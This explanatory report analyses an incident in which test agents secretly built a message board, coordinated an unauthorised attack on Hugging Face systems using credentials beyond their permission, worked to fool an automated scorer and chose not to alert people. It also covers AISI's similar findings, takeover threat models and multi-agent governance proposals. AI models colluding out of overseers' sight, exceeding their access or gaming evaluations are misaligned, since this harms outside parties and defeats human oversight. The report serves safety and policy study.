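The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using credentials it had no right to use. A third, which had probably joined the attack, vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access, on the grounds that this would be manipulative, and the other agent obeyed.

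Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents (less than 0.5%) that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some thought alerting a person wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and others reported the problem to the message board instead.

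These agents were not a random sample because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Its peers' example may have given it an excuse to cheat more than a new intention to do so.

### How the board came back

Agents had used a message board before the one in July. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking for it in storage that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigating an alert connected it to agents using the storage as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.

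After an outage, OpenAI took the storage offline on 5 July and replaced it with a fresh copy without any of the messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet see the significance of the agents' communication. The forum post *Safety's second way* describes this as neglect of a known multi-agent risk that OpenAI had already observed.

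Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving each other messages again, by a different method. Clearing the storage had removed the old messages, but OpenAI had trained these agents while the earlier board existed. According to OpenAI, training with an official collaboration tool taught agents that working together was rewarded, and they applied this lesson where they had no such tool. Further rewards reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms of it, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

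Two boards appeared on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the main one did not know about the other. Messages could outlast the agents that wrote them, and after 13 July a later set of agents rediscovered the main board and adopted its method of signing messages.

### One agent, many copies or obedient subordinates

The best evidence for collective agency is a project to learn about the scorer. On 9 July, one agent suggested that volunteers could arrange for information to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. Several tried it, with limited success, and interest faded. The agent with the large budget later revived the idea and put a series of other agents in charge of it. Several more attempts failed on 10 July. On 11 July, about half a dozen agents helped a volunteer whose message revealed the beginning of the command that ran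 the scorer. The project continued despite repeated failures and changes in leadership, even though its results were useless to the volunteers who produced them. No lone agent could have run this experiment, because it would have stopped running before the result arrived.

The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of collective agency. Hundreds of agents joined with little more than a hope of finding something interesting. All eleven main coordinators had stopped running by early 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. Members of a collective agent should take over from those that disappear, but losing the coordinators was a poor test of this because many other agents stopped at the same time and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. By 13 July, the remaining agents had at least one new coordinator and had mostly moved to a different target.

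About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so many similarities in their behavior may have come from copies making the same choice. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board, and agents readily understood messages that seemed to lack necessary context. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack.

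The agents' similarity doesn't explain the timing as well. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's systems. Copies working alone also wouldn't have divided the attack among themselves. The 90% figure leaves out most of the agents OpenAI launched, of which there were at least tens of thousands, because METR studied only those that had used the board. Comparing those agents with copies that had equally hard tasks but never found the board would show how much the messages mattered.

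Training might also have made the agents behave like obedient subordinates. OpenAI trained its models to launch subagents, hand them tasks and exchange information with them, so an agent might treat a message from an unfamiliar agent as an instruction from its orchestrator. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." But deference explains the attack less well than it explains the sacrifices. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table had an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons for joining the attack, and no single agent was in command. Agents also stalled, argued and vetoed each other's plans.

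These explanations are compatible, and none seems sufficient alone. Training probably made the copies ready to cooperate, and the board then let them specialise and build on each other's results. In some projects, the copies pursued a common aim persistently enough to count as collective agency in a loose sense. The records don't show how the whole group would have behaved under other conditions, so whether it meets the stricter 2026 definition is unknown.

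*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. A commenter on the post suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. That explanation fits many of the agents that joined the attack, but not the volunteers that gave up their own chances of completing their tasks.

*I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm, meaning that they developed norms, made sacrifices for the group and created institutions that could outlast individual members. This describes the longer projects well. But Morris also writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, which their use of words like "collective" cannot establish. He adds that they rewrote the record to make their past actions look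 better. They tried to, but METR found no case in which an agent succeeded, and the agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

### The conditions of the test

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It also left out the standing instructions that its products give a model. Anderson notes that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring systems and used models that refused fewer requests. Some agents could work for days, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product, although customers use it with more safeguards.

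In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. It also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These preliminary results from OpenAI's own tests suggest that the July attack is weak evidence of how often ordinary deployed agents would do this, but they don't settle whether a group could still form around the few that did.

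### Similar behaviour at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also used permissive conditions when it saw agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The figures cover all unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code, so they don't show how common coordination was. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

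The AISI case makes it less likely that the July attack was caused only by something specific to OpenAI, though Anderson considers the coordination in the AISI case less serious. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way to OpenAI, and that confirming this would help show how readily such training produces unsanctioned coordination.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

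The July group mainly wanted to pass a test. Anderson argues that rogue groups (those outside their developers' control) will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. His argument, which loosely follows work by Hu and Mallen, covers how such groups form, how their goals change and which groups survive.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to fail alone and look for allies. Suppose 1% of agents have ambitious goals and half of these look for allies, while only 2% of the other agents do. Agents with ambitious goals then make up about 20% of those looking. Anderson considers the July attack consistent with this argument because the agents mostly sought others after getting stuck. But they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. If impossible tasks lead 20% of the other agents to look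 for allies, agents with ambitious goals make up only about 2.5% of those looking. Anderson expects that as agents become more capable, those that get stuck will mostly be the ones with the most ambitious goals. That seems plausible only if developers also remove impossible tasks, since more capable agents would still get stuck on them.

Anderson suggests, more speculatively, that once a group exists, members with more ambitious goals may try harder to spread them. Anderson concedes that this did not happen in July, when the group kept to its modest aim. But the group's means did expand. Of the 100 agents in the table, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and some sought new abilities because these might be useful to their peers.

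Anything that destroys some groups favours those that are hardest to destroy. Anderson gives the board's return as an example and says that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. But according to OpenAI's account, some staff had noticed the board in June, though incident leaders did not grasp its importance. The example supports his claim about persistence better than his claim about ambition, because a group can be hard to remove and still want only to pass a test. He also worries that accounts of such incidents will enter the training data of future models and make groups more likely to form, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

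Hu and Mallen, who wrote their post for Redwood Research without access to OpenAI's data, discuss how unsanctioned coordination could increase the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. They expect companies to improve security enough to prevent most persistent coordination of this kind in the near term, and stress that their assessment of the takeover risk depends on companies doing so.

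## Rules and responsibilities for interacting agents, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so one company could stop them and read their messages. If twenty firms had run them, nobody could have done that for the whole group.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common rules. A firm can fix most problems on its own in the first setting, but when other organisations are involved it depends on a contract or a platform. On the open internet, there are some controls that nobody can apply.

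The report draws on Alan Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) for commitment devices. They argue that agents need shared systems outside the agents to trace actions to those responsible, shape how agents deal with each other, and help people detect and reverse harm. The paper describes what to build but doesn't specify when using it becomes a duty.

Three other proposals address similar issues. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents inside one organisation. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced a memo that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) reported on another workshop, held in August 2026.

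| Proposal | What to do | Who would do it | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Test the whole group in stages that gradually increase the possible harm | The organisation that runs the agents | From early testing through deployment |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Add human approval, cooling-off periods, joint tests and shared monitoring | Each organisation for its own agents, and a shared platform or agreement for the rest | Each organisation or agreement sets its own limits |
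| Cooperative AI Foundation and Brookings | Identify agents, test them with others, monitor them, report incidents, and reward good behaviour through liability, insurance and procurement | Developers, deployers, evaluators and regulators together | The announcement gives no figure |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Register agents to a legal person, report how deployed models behave, and limit access to payments | Developers, registries and financial institutions, at first mostly without new laws | More strictly for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips |

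Turning these proposals into law would require choosing thresholds. The number of agents is a poor basis for one, since two agents with access to a bank's payment system could do more damage than a thousand that sort documents. How much money a group can move, or which systems it can reach, would better reflect the danger, but a firm could stay below such a threshold by splitting a group in two.

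### Commitments an agent should not be free to make

The Australian report treats commitment devices mainly as a safeguard against broken promises. The earlier examples suggest two kinds of commitment worth prohibiting.

Two kinds of commitment raise concerns: binding threats to harm someone, and commitments that make an agent harder to stop. A court would not enforce Alice's threat to run negative advertisements against Bob, but she made it binding by giving the money to a program that would buy them automatically. A ban on such threats would therefore have to cover whoever runs the program as well as Alice. The second kind can be commercially useful. A supplier's promise is more believable if the supplier can no longer switch off the agent that made it, so firms have a commercial reason to build agents that nobody can correct.

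Ordinary purchases need a milder rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises days later that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent closes a deal above the new limit because it checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation. The report suggests that agents confirm the terms before closing a deal, that a person approve large or irreversible deals, and that either principal be able to cancel during a cooling-off period afterwards.

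A free right to cancel can destroy the commitment, however. Suppose two agents agree on a price of 100, and the market price moves to either 90 or 110 during a two-day cooling-off period. The buyer cancels if the price falls and the seller cancels if it rises, so the deal never survives. If whoever cancels must pay the other side 12, neither gains by cancelling when the price moves by 10. A principal whose agent has mistakenly paid 100 for something worth 60 would still cancel, because losing 12 is better than losing 40. A fee like this keeps most of the promise's credibility and still lets people correct serious mistakes.

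### Nuclear launch decisions

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where governments have said that people must be able to intervene, even if that makes a threat somewhat less credible. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's launch decision.

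These commitments make retaliation somewhat less certain than a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system would have, but they keep the chance that someone like Stanislav Petrov will recognise a false alarm. None of them is a treaty, and a rival can't inspect the command system to check that a government has kept its word. Requiring a human decision also does little good if the person simply trusts the machine's warning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this tendency among people who supervise ordinary agents, and recommends inserting known errors into the work they review to see whether they notice.

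### Who enforces an agent's contract

Courts can already enforce many agreements between agents. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which two programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. The harder questions are what the agents agreed to, whether they had the authority to do so, and whom to sue.

In one of the Australian report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags by 7 March, while the supplier's reads it as 18 crates by 3 July. Each keeps its promise as it understands it. The report recommends that firms agree on definitions beforehand and have both agents restate the terms before committing. The firms' contract should also name an arbitrator and say what counts as evidence.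 But arbitration works at human speed, so agents could make thousands more deals under the same misunderstanding before anyone settles the first dispute.

When agents make contracts on the open internet, it may be impossible for one side to find the other. Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry that links each agent to a legally responsible person or company. The agent's identifier would not show who that is, but the other side could ask the registry when necessary. This would make it easier to sue over a broken contract, if the agent was registered and the responsible party had assets within the court's reach.

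A more radical idea is to let people sue the agent itself. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill backed by President Javier Milei that would create companies owned by people but run entirely by AI agents, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues think this could reassure trading partners, but they warn that owners might use such a company to avoid liability.

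Suppose an owner puts assets worth 10 into one of these companies. Its agents take a gamble with a 90% chance of earning 20 and a 10% chance of causing 500 in harm. The owner can lose at most 10, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 to the owner. Its total value, including the harm to others, is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500 = −32. The owner would refuse the gamble only if the company had to hold more than 180 in assets. Without such a requirement or compulsory insurance, legal personhood could make an agent's promises less reliable.

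### Harm that no single firm caused

When more agents misbehave, it becomes harder to blame any one of them. Suppose five firms' agents share a service that can handle 100 requests a minute. If each sends 20, the service works. If one sends 30 and the rest send 20, it crashes, and that agent's firm is clearly the cause. But if all five send 30, the total is 150, and removing any one agent would still leave 120, so each firm can truthfully argue that the service would have crashed without its agent.

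Courts can handle several sufficient causes, for example by asking whether each contribution was a substantial factor. That works best when every party did something wrong. In this example, 30 requests might be reasonable for each firm, and none may have known what the others were sending. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds no liability framework for harm that results from failed coordination when no single agent's action is harmful. It also cites a comparative legal study that ranks the spread of accountability across several agents as the leading under-regulated risk.

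Recent laws remove some obstacles to holding people and firms liable for harm caused by AI systems. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person recover the full loss from any one of several liable firms. But the claimant must still show that a product was defective and caused the damage. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as when customers overpay because sellers' agents have matched prices.

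Setting rules for each agent's conduct in advance may be easier than dividing the blame afterwards. The Australian report suggests that shared services impose quotas or charge for use. Under a quota of 20 requests, each of the five firms would have broken a rule by sending 30, and the service could have fined each one without proving that that firm caused the crash. But someone has to know the right quota beforehand, which is easier for a web service than for a market or a social network.

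### Observing a group that belongs to several firms

Firms normally monitor only what happens within their own boundaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that each organisation sign records of what its agents do, and that a shared identity system connect these records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly requires a record of every handoff between agents, and it bars any agent from receiving more authority than the agent that delegated the task. Together, these measures would help an investigator follow a buyer's order from one agent to the next and find where an agent exceeded its authority.

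To detect an emerging group, somebody has to analyse all the firms' records together. A marketplace operator could look for sellers' agents that keep raising prices in step, and suspend them automatically. The Australian report argues that monitoring for price collusion has to be compulsory, because sellers profit from the collusion and customers bear the cost. It adds that training agents against the monitoring signal could teach them to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

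Monitoring official message channels might also have missed the July attack, because the agents made their own channel. A monitor would have to look for unexpected ways that one agent's output reaches another.

No operator on the open internet can see the whole group of agents, and even counting them is difficult. The Australian report cites security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many seemingly independent agents may therefore be acting for a much smaller number of people.

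Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers publish quarterly reports on their deployed models, including attempts by agents inside AI companies to escape or collude. They argue that the cost would be modest because developers already have most of the data. These reports would be most useful for groups of agents that all run on one company's models. If a group mixed models from several developers, each developer might see only a few harmless-looking actions.

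Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* recommends public registries and a central place to report incidents, and suggests international shipping law as a model for cooperation. Incident reporting seems the easiest of these to introduce because it doesn't require every agent to have an identity. A firm could report that unfamiliar agents had coordinated on its systems without knowing who owned them.

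### Approving models and approving groups

Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The off-switch results in an earlier section prove this for one property, since agents that would each wait for approval when acting alone may proceed without it when acting together. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the group itself, starting with simulations and expanding only gradually. The 2026 Australian report adds deliberate faults to the tests, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message, to see whether the group contains the problem or makes it worse.

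The report suggests that when several firms are involved, their agreement should require joint tests in a shared environment. A firm that doesn't know whose agents its own will meet can build stand-ins for them, but the test is then only as good as the firm's guesses about those agents. Nobody could test every combination, since twenty models can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five, even before anyone varies the instructions, tools or number of copies. Regulators could instead require tests of the groups a firm plans to run and of a few standard situations, such as conflicting instructions or a chance to fix prices.

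Existing law mostly evaluates one model or system at a time. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that takes no account of how many copies run together. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* leaves out these duties when it describes the Act's provisions on general-purpose models as focused on training data and copyright.

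The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, goes further than the Act's text by listing collusion, conflict and miscoordination with other AI systems among the tendencies that can create systemic risk. The code therefore gives developers that follow it some reason to study interactions, but it doesn't require them to test their models together with other companies' agents.

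The EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight and robustness cover only high-risk systems. Agents are not a high-risk category in themselves, but an agent that screened job applicants would qualify as high-risk because of its use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation, its division of enforcement duties and the resources governments provide can all make it a poor fit for agents.

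California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It defines those risks by what a frontier model might do and does not separately require developers to test groups of interacting agents. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also define their capability thresholds by what a model might do, without a separate requirement for group tests. Developers have run some of these tests, including Anthropic's experiments and Andon Labs' vending-machine arena, but neither framework made release conditional on passing one.

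Official guidance has moved faster than binding law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists work that treats interactions among agents as a distinct risk. This work comes from US standards officials, several countries' cybersecurity agencies, Singapore's media and technology regulator and a Chinese standards committee. The committee's list of risks includes agents that become deadlocked in a conflict, but naming a risk falls well short of specifying a test that a group of agents has to pass.

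### The case against new rules

Much of the evidence comes from simulations, and the July attack took place under unusually permissive test conditions. Deliberately connected agents also seem uncommon in business. In its consultations with industry, the Gradient Institute found that most organisations were not building them in mid-2026, except for coding tools that launch helpers. Many customer-facing agents had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, described the governance of agents as "in its infancy", with only a handful of researchers. Detailed rules written now could make today's guesses hard to revise.

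The Australian report makes the opposite argument about infrastructure, that shared identity systems and ways to stop a spreading failure are cheaper to build while few agents depend on them and may be impossible to add later. This argument is stronger for incident reports and common record formats, which firms can revise as they learn, than for a licensing system based on a group test that nobody has yet validated.

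Oversight is also expensive. Suppose 100 agents each ask for approval three times an hour and a person needs four minutes to judge each request. The firm would need 20 reviewers at all times. If software approved the 95% of requests that looked harmless, one reviewer would be enough. But a group of agents could still do harm through steps that each looked harmless, as the GTG-1002 hackers' agents did. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* quotes Google as expecting that it will take "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its internal agents. Smaller firms would find such costs harder to bear.

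Monitoring can itself harm privacy and competition. An identity registry could reveal what people buy and whom they deal with, and people might have to prove repeatedly that they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues suggest collecting little data and leaving sensitive details with a neutral third party. But monitoring for collusion requires much more information than a name. If a marketplace collected every seller's prices and its agent's reasoning, a leak would give the sellers the information they need to form a cartel. If the marketplace also sold its own goods, it could use the information against its competitors.

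Whoever runs the registry or the emergency stop would also gain power over everyone who depends on them. A government could block its critics' agents, and a large developer could make its own identity system a condition of doing business. Several competing registries would reduce this danger, but they would have to recognise each other's records, and a banned agent might move to the least careful one. Similarly, Hadfield and colleagues warn that if ordinary payment systems become too restrictive, agents may switch to cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight and make transactions hard to reverse.
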